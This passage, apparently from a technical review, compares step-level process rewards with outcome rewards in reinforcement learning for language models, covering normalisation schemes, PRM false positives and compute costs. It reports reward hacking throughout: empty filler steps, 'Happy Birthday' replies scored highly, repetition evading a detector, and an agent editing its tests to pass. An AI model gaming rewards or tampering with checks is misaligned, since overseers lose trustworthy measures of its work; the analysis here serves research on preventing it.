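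Ding and colleagues offer a hypothesis about the cause, supported by one run. Suppose five early tokens each have an advantage of −0.2, and a later token has +0.6. The negative advantages total −1.0, so training may make the whole passage less likely, even though it leads to a good step. A necessary but unimpressive opening could disappear as a result. This explains why a particular response might become rarer, but not why shorter responses should replace it.

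Their remedy normalises each process score with fixed numbers instead of the group's own statistics. It subtracts 0.5, divides by 0.289 and adds the attempt's outcome reward minus the group mean. This stops normalisation from inflating small differences between scores to the same scale as large ones, but it doesn't give the outcome priority. If half of a group succeeds, a failed attempt has an outcome term of −0.5. A step that the PRM scores at 0.8 gets about +1.04, so its total advantage is +0.54 and the update reinforces it. In an all-fail group, the outcome term is zero, so the advantage depends only on the PRM score.

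On MATH500, PRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 49.8% to 64.4%, compared with 61.2% for GRPO. Adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward gave 64.0%, only two fewer correct answers out of 500. PRPO's accuracy also depends heavily on how it divides a response into steps. It reached 64.4% with boundaries placed where the model was most uncertain, but evenly spaced boundaries gave 29.8% and random ones 2.4%, both below the model's accuracy before training. The formula was the same in all three cases, so it cannot by itself prevent a collapse in accuracy.

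### Which remedies restore a guarantee?

**Removing the division** restores the guarantees most fully. If the trainer scores whole attempts and subtracts only the group mean, the expected update again follows the gradient of $J+cK$, though it is slightly smaller because each attempt counts towards its own group mean. On the hard bug, repair has an expected total 0.017 higher, and the update favours it in proportion to that difference. The earlier results about coefficients and potentials then apply, with the same limits. For example, a bonus above about 0.0067 per step would still make looking busy the better route.

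The optimiser can weaken this protection. Adam, the usual choice, scales each update inversely to the size of recent gradients, so it could enlarge a small process signal again during a long series of failures. Yu notes that, in other experiments, Adam largely cancelled the effect of changing the loss scale. Both Wang and Yu found that training did not collapse when they left out the division from the start, but neither tested whether a healthy agent would get through a long period without successes.

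Removing the division is a drawback when the smaller reward matters. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and a smaller one for following the required format. Over five runs, GRPO without the division learned to make correct calls at least as well as ordinary GRPO, but failed to converge on the format.

Filtering by outcome removes the groups in which the coefficient cancels. In a group of four with both successes and failures, the standard deviation of the outcomes is at least 0.43, so a small process reward has a small effect. On the hard bug, the filtered update favours repair. Filtering lets the designer control the process reward's weight through the coefficient again, but it does not recover the exact gradient of $J+cK$, because dividing by the standard deviation still gives some prompts more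 weight than others. It also discards the all-fail groups, which are often the reason for adding a process reward.

The filter must also remove all-success groups. Yu's outcome filter did so, while Wang's removed only all-fail groups. The filter also requires each attempt to clearly pass or fail. In WebShop, a simulated shopping task, attempts earn partial scores, so all-fail groups do not form. The prediction reward still reduced success from 60.4% to 1.0% in a small version of the shop and from 29.2% to 0.5% in a large one, probably because task scores within a group were too similar to outweigh the prediction reward. Occasional wrong outcomes seem less harmful. When Yu reversed 15% of the outcomes at random, the filtered model still reached an estimated accuracy of 0.756.

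Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalises each reward separately within the group before adding the results. Suppose a group has two attempts and two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the worse attempt earns neither. Ordinary GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the better attempt earns one reward or both. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to preserve such differences, and it outperformed GRPO in tests on tool use, mathematics and code.

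For a heuristic process reward, however, GDPO cancels the reward's scale in mixed groups as well, so multiplying the raw reward by any positive number has no effect in any group. The designer has to weight the normalised advantage instead. A weight of 0.1 would reduce the all-fail advantages from ±1.34 to ±0.13, but that is still too much for the hard bug, where successes are so rare that the update favours looking busy unless the weight is below about 0.02. GDPO then normalises the combined advantages across the whole batch, which cancels this weight too if every attempt in the batch fails.

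Wang's test fits this analysis. Separate normalisation prevented a complete collapse, but both runs ended below every run without the prediction reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, also normalise the process, outcome and format rewards separately. They add a length correction because summing step scores forward can favour long responses when the scores are positive and short ones when they are negative. They report consistent gains over GRPO in mathematics and question answering, which support the combination of methods but don't establish that the weight keeps its intended meaning when successes are rare.

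Another option is to tie the bonus to the outcome. Liu and colleagues suggest giving an easy reward only when a harder one reaches a threshold. If that threshold is a correct answer, failed attempts get no process reward, so every advantage is zero in a group where all attempts fail. When every attempt succeeds, normalisation still cancels the bonus's coefficient.

*Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) avoids this by adding its bonus after normalisation and capping it at a fixed fraction of the advantage's size. With a suitable fraction, the bonus cannot change the sign of an advantage, and it disappears when the advantage is zero. But this protection depends on the outcome reward. In the paper's experiments, a wrong answer earned −0.5 with the required formatting and −1 without it, so a group of wrong answers with mixed formatting has full-size advantages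 and can still receive the bonus.

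## Whether step scores or final answers mislead more

Step scores can be wrong even when a designer controls how strongly they affect training. Final answers can mislead too, because a model can reach a correct answer through incorrect logic. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts this as reward hacking, along with meaningless repetition and reasoning that never solves the problem. Scoring steps can also encourage a model to keep writing more of them.

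### Right answers from faulty reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. It measured *final-answer error*, the share of questions the model got wrong, and *trace error*, the share of its correct answers for which human raters found a mistake in the reasoning.

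One question asks how many face masks a man uses in 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12. The answer is right, so an outcome reward reinforces the nonsensical sentence along with the correct steps.

Uesato and colleagues trained the outcome version by repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. They trained the process version to imitate solutions written by people. Each model then generated 96 solutions per question, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. After each step, the *outcome reward model* (ORM) predicted whether the final answer would be right, while the process reward model (PRM) predicted whether the steps so far were correct.

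| What the model learned from | What chose the solution | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Its own correct answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Its own solutions with high ORM scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 |

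With majority voting, the outcome-trained model and the model that imitated people got almost the same number of answers right. But the outcome-trained model gave a correct answer with faulty reasoning on about 15% of all questions, compared with 9% for the imitation model.

These trace error rates are rough estimates. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both raters see it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. The process version also had far more to learn from, since a human solution contains hundreds of tokens and a final answer contains at most four. Because the experiments used repeated fine-tuning instead of a policy gradient, they don't test any of the advantage estimates discussed so far.

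The last row is the most surprising, because an ORM learns only from final answers, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the ORM than working out the answer. Training on solutions the ORM scored highly, instead of on those with correct answers, reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. So a model can learn to recognise sound steps from final answers, even when rewarding those answers directly does not produce sound steps.

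*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a similar effect. It trains a model to judge whether a solution's answer is right and rewards only that verdict, but the model's written checks of the steps also improve. This works when faulty steps usually lead to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be unusual in this respect.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for step labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained reward models on identical sets of solutions, changing only whether the labels came from a large PRM's judgement of each step, its judgement of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step labels produced the best reward model at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The PRM's whole-solution labels also beat the final-answer check, whose main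 weakness is that it accepts flawed solutions with correct answers. Lightman and colleagues add that the MATH benchmark may exaggerate this weakness.

Later work has limited the conclusion in two ways. First, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) notes that PRMs typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and that on those harder problems they did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. Second, a PRM that picks the best of several finished solutions has no influence on how they were written, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy changes in response to the scores and can learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

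### Rewarding the steps an overseer approves

Some designers want sound steps for their own sake, so they intend the departure from the outcome objective. A pupil, for example, needs a correct explanation as well as a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues also give a safety reason for step-level feedback. An assistant that maximises users' total satisfaction may learn to steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, an action earns no extra reward when it later changes their preferences, so training gives the assistant no incentive to change them.

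*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turns this argument into a training method. An action earns

$$r^I_t + r^A_t,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training maximises this sum separately at each step, as if $\gamma$ were zero. The overseer looks ahead, but no later reward flows back to earlier actions.

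Suppose the coding agent can edit the tests so that they always pass. Editing them earns an outcome reward of 1, while repairing the code earns 0.6 on average, so outcome training favours tampering by 0.4. Under MONA, the only reward for the first step is the overseer's approval. If the overseer sees no good reason for the edit and scores it 0.1, but scores the repair 0.6, the agent learns to repair the code. The last step still earns a reward when the tests pass, but MONA does not credit that reward to the earlier edit.

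If the overseer mistakes the edit for a useful correction and gives it 0.7, the agent still learns to tamper. *MONA* accepts this risk because single-step hacking should be easier to address than a multi-step plan. The method can also perform poorly when the agent is honest. If the overseer wrongly prefers looking busy to making the repair, failed tests will not correct the agent, so its performance depends on the overseer's foresight.

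Uesato and colleagues' PRM training was short-sighted in the same way. At each step, the model wrote 96 candidates, kept the one that the PRM scored highest and continued from it. Starting from the model that imitated human solutions, final-answer error was 12.9% and trace error was 3.8%. With the ORM, which was trained on final answers, the errors were 12.7% and 3.4%, so human step labels brought no visible benefit. In school mathematics, though, there is little to gain from a bad process, so this did not test MONA's main purpose.

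### How summed scores reward repetition

The case against step scores is strongest when a policy trains on them for a long time. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with PPO. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step added its PRM score, between 0 and 1.

The model learned to split its solutions into short, empty steps. On a question about a number sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but each one still raised the total. The attempt scored 146.42 overall, so the 5 points for a correct answer made little difference.

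Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and further training made the model worse. The outcome reward alone raised accuracy to 30.6%. Adding the score from an outcome reward model (ORM) to the outcome reward changed nothing, presumably because a prediction of the outcome adds little when the reward already includes the actual outcome.

The PRM's training labels were also lenient. A step counted as correct if any of eight completions from that point reached the right answer, so a step from which each completion has only a 20% chance of success counts as correct 83% of the time.

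Gao and colleagues propose two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $p_k$ and caps the result at zero:

$$\min(p_k-\eta,\,0).$$

With $\eta = 0.8$, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.3 gets a reward of −0.5. Repeating a good step therefore gains nothing, while adding a poor one lowers the total reward.

*Delta* subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the outcome reward. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, their rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8, and the last step's is 0 before the outcome reward is added. The sums from each step onward are 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0, so each step's return is its own score, if it has one, plus the outcome reward. Delta therefore has the same effect as adding the score to that step's advantage.

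Gao and colleagues point out that the process rewards for a whole solution now sum to the first step's score, however long the solution is. The model can still have an incentive to add filler steps. When it decides whether to finish, the final step gets no process score, but another filler step might get 0.9. The update would then favour the filler, even though it adds nothing to the solution's total. This happens because each step's reward depends on the next step, but the next step's return-to-go leaves out that earlier reward. Applying Clip first removes the incentive, since no step can then score above zero.

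Clip alone reached 30.3%, Delta alone 30.7% and the combination 31.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested the combination on six models. Compared with the outcome reward alone, it changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points when the models always chose the most probable token, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points when they sampled. The remedies prevented a severe failure, but adding the PRM improved accuracy little over the outcome reward alone.

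*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies still often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. In its experiment on a single calculus problem, a correct answer earns full reward regardless of the process score, and an attempt that loops without reaching that answer loses 0.3.

### Scoring an attempt by its worst step

In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues proposed PURE, which replaces the sum of step rewards with the minimum. They noticed that people who use a PRM to choose between finished solutions usually judge each one by its lowest step score, and they argue that training should do the same.

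In the following invented attempt, the model plans well, makes a mistake and ends with a wrong answer:

| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | +0.8 | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| Restate the plan | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Make a wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Continue from the result | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| State a wrong answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

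Summing the step scores gives planning a large positive credit even though the attempt fails, and another planning step that scored +0.8 would raise the credit at the start to +1.9. Taking the minimum gives the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and zero to later steps. The extra planning step would then leave the credit unchanged.

PURE approximates this rule by giving each step a weight proportional to $e^{-r/T}$, where $r$ is its score and $T$ is 0.1. In the example, the wrong calculation gets 95% of the weight. The trainer multiplies each score by its weight, then sums the weighted scores from each step onward as usual.

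When every score is positive, the rule can favour a worse step over a better one. Suppose the first step scores 0.3. A second step that scores 0.9 comes after the worst step and gets zero credit, but one that scores 0.2 becomes the worst step and gets +0.2. Giving every step the minimum score of the whole attempt would remove this bias, but all the steps would then get the same credit again. Cheng and colleagues don't discuss the problem, and their results don't show how much it matters.

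They trained a PRM on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, and used it to train three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With the sum, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25, even when some problems also had an outcome reward. By step 80, its average score was about 30, below the 39.5 it had before training. The minimum gave these averages over five benchmarks:

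| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Outcome only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| PRM only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| PRM, plus outcome on a tenth of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The PRM did about as well as the outcome reward, and combining them did best, with an average of 53.3. But most of that lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5 and each reward alone scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the three averages differ by less than a point. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so the table doesn't show what happened to models that collapsed later.

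Every run that used only the PRM eventually collapsed. In the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the PRM's reward rose sharply from training step 270 while correctness fell. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, whether or not anything follows, so it gave these replies high scores. Removing the sum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it, which supports the DeepSeek team's reason for dropping PRMs.

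Outcome rewards didn't always prevent collapse either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process reward in a run that also used outcome rewards, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that the verifier accepted because they still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Marking solutions as wrong when a detector flagged repetition hardly helped, because the model produced other forms of repetition that the detector missed.

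In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine the PRM's signals into a single reward for the whole attempt instead of rewarding each step, with a learned mechanism that emphasises critical steps. They report less reward hacking and 36.7% accuracy on AIME 2024. This changes how the scores are combined, but the method still depends on the PRM to detect wrong steps.

### Plausible steps that are wrong

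Process reward models (PRMs) are often poor at detecting wrong steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) traces this weakness to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, because a single error makes a solution incorrect even though its other steps may be correct. A PRM trained on such data to classify steps one at a time tends to approve too many of them.

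On PRMBench, a demanding test of error detection, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. The other PRMs had different mixes of these two errors. GenPRM-7B accepted only 26% of the wrong steps but rejected almost half of the correct ones.

The chance that an approved step is correct therefore depends on how often the policy makes mistakes. With the Qwen PRM's error rates, if 90% of a policy's steps are correct, an approved step is correct about 93% of the time. If only half are correct, this falls to 58%. A PRM's approval is least reliable on hard problems, where designers most want step scores.

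Policy optimisation then magnifies the errors. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference policy, the best policy for the PRM's scores satisfies

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to take a correct step that scores 0.8 and a wrong one that scores 0.9. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the optimised policy takes the wrong step 2.7 times as often as the correct one. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.02$, the same scoring error makes it take the wrong step almost 150 times as often.

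The exponential magnifies errors in both directions, so it doesn't explain why Agrawal and colleagues consider false positives worse than false negatives. Their argument for that comes from best-of-$N$ selection, in which a judge chooses one of $N$ responses. Let $p$ be the share of responses that are correct and $\alpha$ the share of wrong ones that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts every correct response, then as $N$ grows, the chance of choosing a correct one approaches

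$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 71%, and more samples cannot raise it. With $p = 0.02$, the limit is 17%. If the judge accepts no wrong responses but rejects some correct ones, more samples eventually produce a correct response that it accepts, and the limit is 100%.

This contrast holds only when the judge makes just one kind of error. If it accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects half of the correct ones, the limit in the first example falls from 71% to 56%. The theorem also assumes a fixed policy, but training makes accepted responses more common. A wrong step that earns a high score appears more often in the next batch and earns more reward there. A correct step that is scored too low becomes rarer, which does more harm if the policy has no other correct route.

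Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM to rank a correct step above a wrong one that follows the same partial solution. To get harder wrong steps without human labels, it treats a later step from the same solution as wrong at the current point because it comes too early. On PRMBench, the false-positive rate fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the false-negative rate rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Some of the rise in false negatives may come from these training pairs, since a step that skips ahead can be a legitimate shortcut.

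The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.5% on GSM8K when trained with PRISM, versus 31.2% with the original PRM. The gain was 1.6 points on MATH-500, and PRISM did slightly worse on two other benchmarks. The comparison includes neither the untrained model nor a run on outcome rewards, so it shows that PRISM was usually the better PRM, but not whether either PRM improved the model or beat outcome rewards.

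A designer can also retrain the PRM as the policy changes, as PRIME does, or remove the average bonus for wrong attempts, as PROGRS does. Neither guarantees that the PRM will rank the next wrong step correctly.

### Steps that a program can check

Formal proofs remove much of this uncertainty. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a proof consists of commands called *tactics*, which turn the goal into simpler ones until none remain. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean to score every tactic during GRPO training, so it doesn't need a learned PRM.

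If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. The trainer subtracts the share of proofs in the group that passed from each score to get a process term, which it adds to the outcome advantage at the first token of each tactic. If a quarter of the proofs passed, the process term is +0.75 for a tactic in a complete proof, −0.30 for a tactic before the first error in a failed proof, and −0.35 for a tactic at or after the error.

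The small penalty for valid tactics is sensible because a proof can establish any number of true facts without getting closer to the goal. A positive reward for each valid tactic, summed from the current step to the end of the proof, would encourage unnecessary steps, even though Lean had checked each one correctly.

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter provers and gave them 64 attempts at each theorem. The table shows the percentage of theorems they proved:

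| Training reward | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 56.7 | 19.1 | 57.2 | 17.7 |
| Outcome only | 57.9 | 19.0 | 57.4 | 17.6 |
| Tactics only | 56.8 | 17.9 | 57.8 | 17.6 |
| Outcome and tactics | 59.2 | 19.0 | 57.8 | 18.5 |

The combination did at least as well as the outcome reward in every column, but its largest lead was 1.3 points, and many of the results varied by half a point or more between evaluations. Every tactic in a complete proof scores 1, so tactic scores include the outcome. Even so, tactic scores alone did no better overall than outcomes alone. Kim and Yun did not compare Lean's scores with a learned PRM's, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the mechanical check contributed.

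The main objection to outcome rewards is that a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. This doesn't apply in Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Tactic scores can still help when every attempt fails, without introducing false approvals.

Fewer tasks outside mathematics allow such complete checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a check for each operation in a program from its declared input and output types. The trainer runs these checks directly instead of predicting their results, so there is no learned judge for the policy to exploit. But an operation can return a wrong value of the right type, so the risk of false approval depends on how much of the step's purpose the check covers.

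### When each signal is the smaller risk

Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. Completeness is harder to achieve than reliability. Suppose a model solves 5% of questions by sound reasoning and guesses on the rest. If each question has four options, only 17% of its correct answers come from sound reasoning. If a guess succeeds only 1% of the time, as it might with a numerical answer, the share is 84%. Final answers are therefore less likely to mislead than step scores when a wrong method rarely produces a right answer. Formal proofs meet this condition, and mathematics problems with numerical answers usually come close.

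Final-answer scores can mislead when they come from weak tests or satisfaction ratings, because a bad method may be the easiest way to score well. More training on those scores then makes the problem worse. Step scores are less risky here if the overseer can recognise a harmful step when it occurs, such as an agent editing its own tests. They also matter when a mistake does damage that a correct final result can't undo.

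How much a learned PRM misleads depends as much on the amount of optimisation against it as on the task. Lightman and colleagues' result supports using a PRM to choose among finished solutions. It gives much less support to training on the scores for hundreds of updates, because the same kind of PRM that ranks ordinary solutions well may give a high score to "Happy Birthday". In training, it is safer to use the PRM to supplement a sound outcome check, and to track the success rate separately from the process reward. On problems that the policy never solves, the outcome check can't show whether a rising process score reflects better reasoning, so the designer has to rely on mechanical checks or on people reading the attempts.

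## Whether finer credit pays for its compute

Even an accurate step score may not be worth producing, because the same compute could be used for more attempts and updates. How much the score must improve each update to justify that compute depends on its source.

Sampled continuations are usually the most expensive source. Suppose an attempt has $m$ steps of equal length, and the trainer samples $k$ continuations after every step except the last. An early continuation has almost the whole attempt left to write and a late one has very little, so the average continuation costs half an attempt. Scoring one attempt therefore costs about as much text as

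$$\frac{k(m-1)}{2}$$

further attempts. With four continuations at each of five cuts, that is ten extra attempts for every one that the policy learns from.

A PRM processes a finished attempt in one pass, which is much faster than generating it, although a 7-billion-parameter PRM does over four times as much arithmetic per token as a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Producing its training data can also take a lot of compute. Setlur and colleagues sampled about 6 million continuations per base policy to train their process advantage verifiers, and the sixfold saving in iterations doesn't count these. PRIME's 2.5-fold gain is also measured in samples, not compute.

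A critic mainly increases memory use. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic and its optimiser take up 112 GB, and each update also has to train the critic.

### Sampling values instead of learning them

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced PPO's critic with sampled continuations. A language model's state is just text, so the trainer can return to any point in an attempt by giving the model everything written up to there. From the start of each reasoning step, the current policy writes $K$ continuations $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$, and their average outcome estimates the value of that state:

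$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A_t=r_t+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

Every token in the step gets the advantage $\hat A_t$, and the trainer then discards the continuations.

This is the same formula as GAE with $\lambda=0$, where a wrong critic biases the update. Sampled values are noisy but correct on average, so VinePPO's update is unbiased even with $K=1$. For example, when the coding agent chooses repair, its chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.6. With the default $K=9$, the estimated advantage averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.23. The outcome minus the true value also averages 0.2, but its standard deviation is 0.49.

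Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correct final answers. To check PPO's critic, they estimated the true value of each state from 256 continuations. For the larger model on MATH, the share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose to 65% during training, while the share for VinePPO, which estimates each value from nine continuations, stayed between 70% and 90%. VinePPO's accurate estimates must come mostly from states where success or failure was already nearly certain. When the true value is 0.5, nine continuations cannot give an estimate within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible values are 4/9 and 5/9.

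The critic did worse on a ranking test. Given five possible next steps from the same state, it picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. Yet its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. It had probably learned which problems were easy but not which steps helped on a given problem, and advantages depend on how much each step helps.

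Every method had 64 training attempts per question, and VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both datasets. Its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one, but it needed far fewer updates. It matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and two-thirds with the large one. Raising $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy and shortened training overall.

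These results are less informative about GRPO. The 64 attempts don't include VinePPO's continuations, and the time savings are relative to PPO, which trains a critic that GRPO doesn't need.

### Equal updates, equal tokens and equal time

Singh and colleagues compared sampled credit with outcome-only GRPO at equal compute. They did 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and tested step rewards on four of the models. Before each set of runs, they recorded their hypotheses and main comparisons in their own files, but not in a public registry. They counted every generated token, including those in discarded continuations, and the GPU time of every training stage.

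Their main step reward again adds each segment's change in estimated success to the GRPO advantage, but without centring or normalising the change. It uses $k$ continuations at each of the five cuts. At $k=4$, continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, consistent with the ten extra attempts for each original one calculated above. The budget for Qwen2.5-1.5B was 12.25 million tokens, enough for 50 updates with the step reward or 584 without it.

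In five paired runs, the step reward led by 1.5 percentage points at equal updates but trailed by 14.3 at equal tokens. Singh and colleagues then repeated the experiment with twelve new random seeds and tried fewer continuations:

| Compared with outcome-only GRPO | $k=4$ | $k=2$ | $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates within the budget (GRPO made 599) | 50 | 92 | 163 |
| Accuracy at equal updates (points) | +1.0 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
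| Accuracy at equal tokens (points) | −14.9 | −11.2 | −6.8 |
| Accuracy at equal training time (points) | −7.8 | −5.1 | −2.2 |

The deficit is smaller at equal time than at equal tokens because continuation tokens take less time. The GPU generates them in large batches, and the trainer never computes an update from them. With $k=4$, a run used its token budget in 0.14 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 0.43. The same reward also trailed by 8 to 10 points at equal tokens on three Qwen3 models.

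The step size may explain part of this deficit. Every run in the table used the same learning rate, so 50 updates could not move the policy nearly as far as 599. A more accurate update might tolerate a larger step, but Singh and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for the step reward. In a pilot with three seeds, taking four optimiser steps on each batch raised the accuracy of the $k=4$ reward by 7.7 points and lowered GRPO's by 5.9. This suggests the step reward had been making too few updates. With four steps per batch, it was still 7.1 points behind GRPO with one.

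The equal-time comparison in the table stops when training with the step reward has used all its tokens, so it can't show whether the step reward would catch up later. A further study with eight seeds trained each variant for as long as GRPO took to use its whole budget, about 1.3 GPU-hours, and raised the limit on solution length from 380 to 768 tokens.

| Variant | Points behind GRPO at equal time | 95% interval |
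|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | 3.3 | 2.4 to 4.3 |
| One continuation per cut | 1.1 | −0.5 to 2.8 |
| VinePPO-style, four optimiser steps per batch | 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| Two continuations per cut, also used for training | 5.2 | 4.1 to 6.3 |

Training on the continuations to avoid wasting them increased the time per iteration from 6 seconds to 45. The VinePPO-style variant learned fastest at first and then levelled off. It matched GRPO when it reached its token budget, after about 0.5 hours, and was behind only in the longer comparison. The single-continuation result is inconclusive because its interval includes a gain of half a point.

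### Scores without continuations

Singh and colleagues also tested a low-compute critic, a linear model that predicts success from the policy's own internal activations. One version rewarded each segment with the change in the prediction, and the other used the prediction as a baseline, subtracting it from the outcome. Over 24 seeds at equal tokens, the segment-reward version finished 0.4 points behind GRPO and the baseline version finished 0.7 points ahead. But fitting the critic increased training time by almost a quarter, and at equal training time the two versions trailed GRPO by 1.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

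This critic explained only about a quarter of the variance in the true values, with a mean squared error of 0.057 against a variance of 0.076. Estimates from four sampled continuations had an error of 0.010. A more accurate critic could therefore improve on the near-tie with GRPO.

In a three-seed pilot with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM), accuracy fell to about 4% under an adaptation of DeepSeekMath's process version of GRPO, with or without the outcome reward. When the trainer used the same PRM only as a state-dependent baseline, accuracy didn't collapse, but it stayed within 0.2 points of GRPO's, so there was no gain to justify the compute needed to run the PRM.

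### Spending the compute on prompts

Compute can also go into choosing better prompts. In each iteration, Singh and colleagues had a critic predict the policy's success on 24 candidate prompts. They kept the six with predictions closest to 50%, added two at random, and trained with ordinary outcome rewards. The selection takes one forward pass over the candidates and generates no extra text.

With the filter, Qwen3-0.6B gained 1.7 points at equal tokens and 1.0 at equal time, and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 0.8 and 0.5. Choosing eight of the same candidates at random gave no clear gain, so the benefit came from the choice of prompts. But the other four models showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems. The filter helped mainly when the policy was likely to fail on more than half of the candidates, because it then shifted training toward easier prompts.

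Generating groups of attempts first and then discarding those in which every attempt has the same outcome takes more compute. On two Qwen3 models, this method finished 1.8 points behind GRPO with the same number of tokens, because the discarded attempts used some of those tokens.

Even the filter's gain is modest. GRPO came within half a point of the filter on both models when training started with twice the learning rate.

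### Can a gradient test replace a training run?

A full training run takes a lot of compute, so a designer would like to check a step reward on a few batches first. Singh and colleagues examined two such tests. Each compares $u$, the update the step reward would produce, with $h$, an estimate of the accuracy gradient from separate samples.

The *alignment* test isolates what a step reward adds to GRPO. GRPO gives all tokens in an attempt the same advantage, so its update is a weighted sum of one vector per attempt. Part of a step reward's update may be equivalent to changing those weights. The test removes that part from both $u$ and $h$ and measures the cosine of the angle between the remainders, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the sampled reward, the cosine averaged 0.84 over four batches. Shuffling the scores within each solution reduced it to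 about zero, so the test detects whether the credit goes to the right segments.

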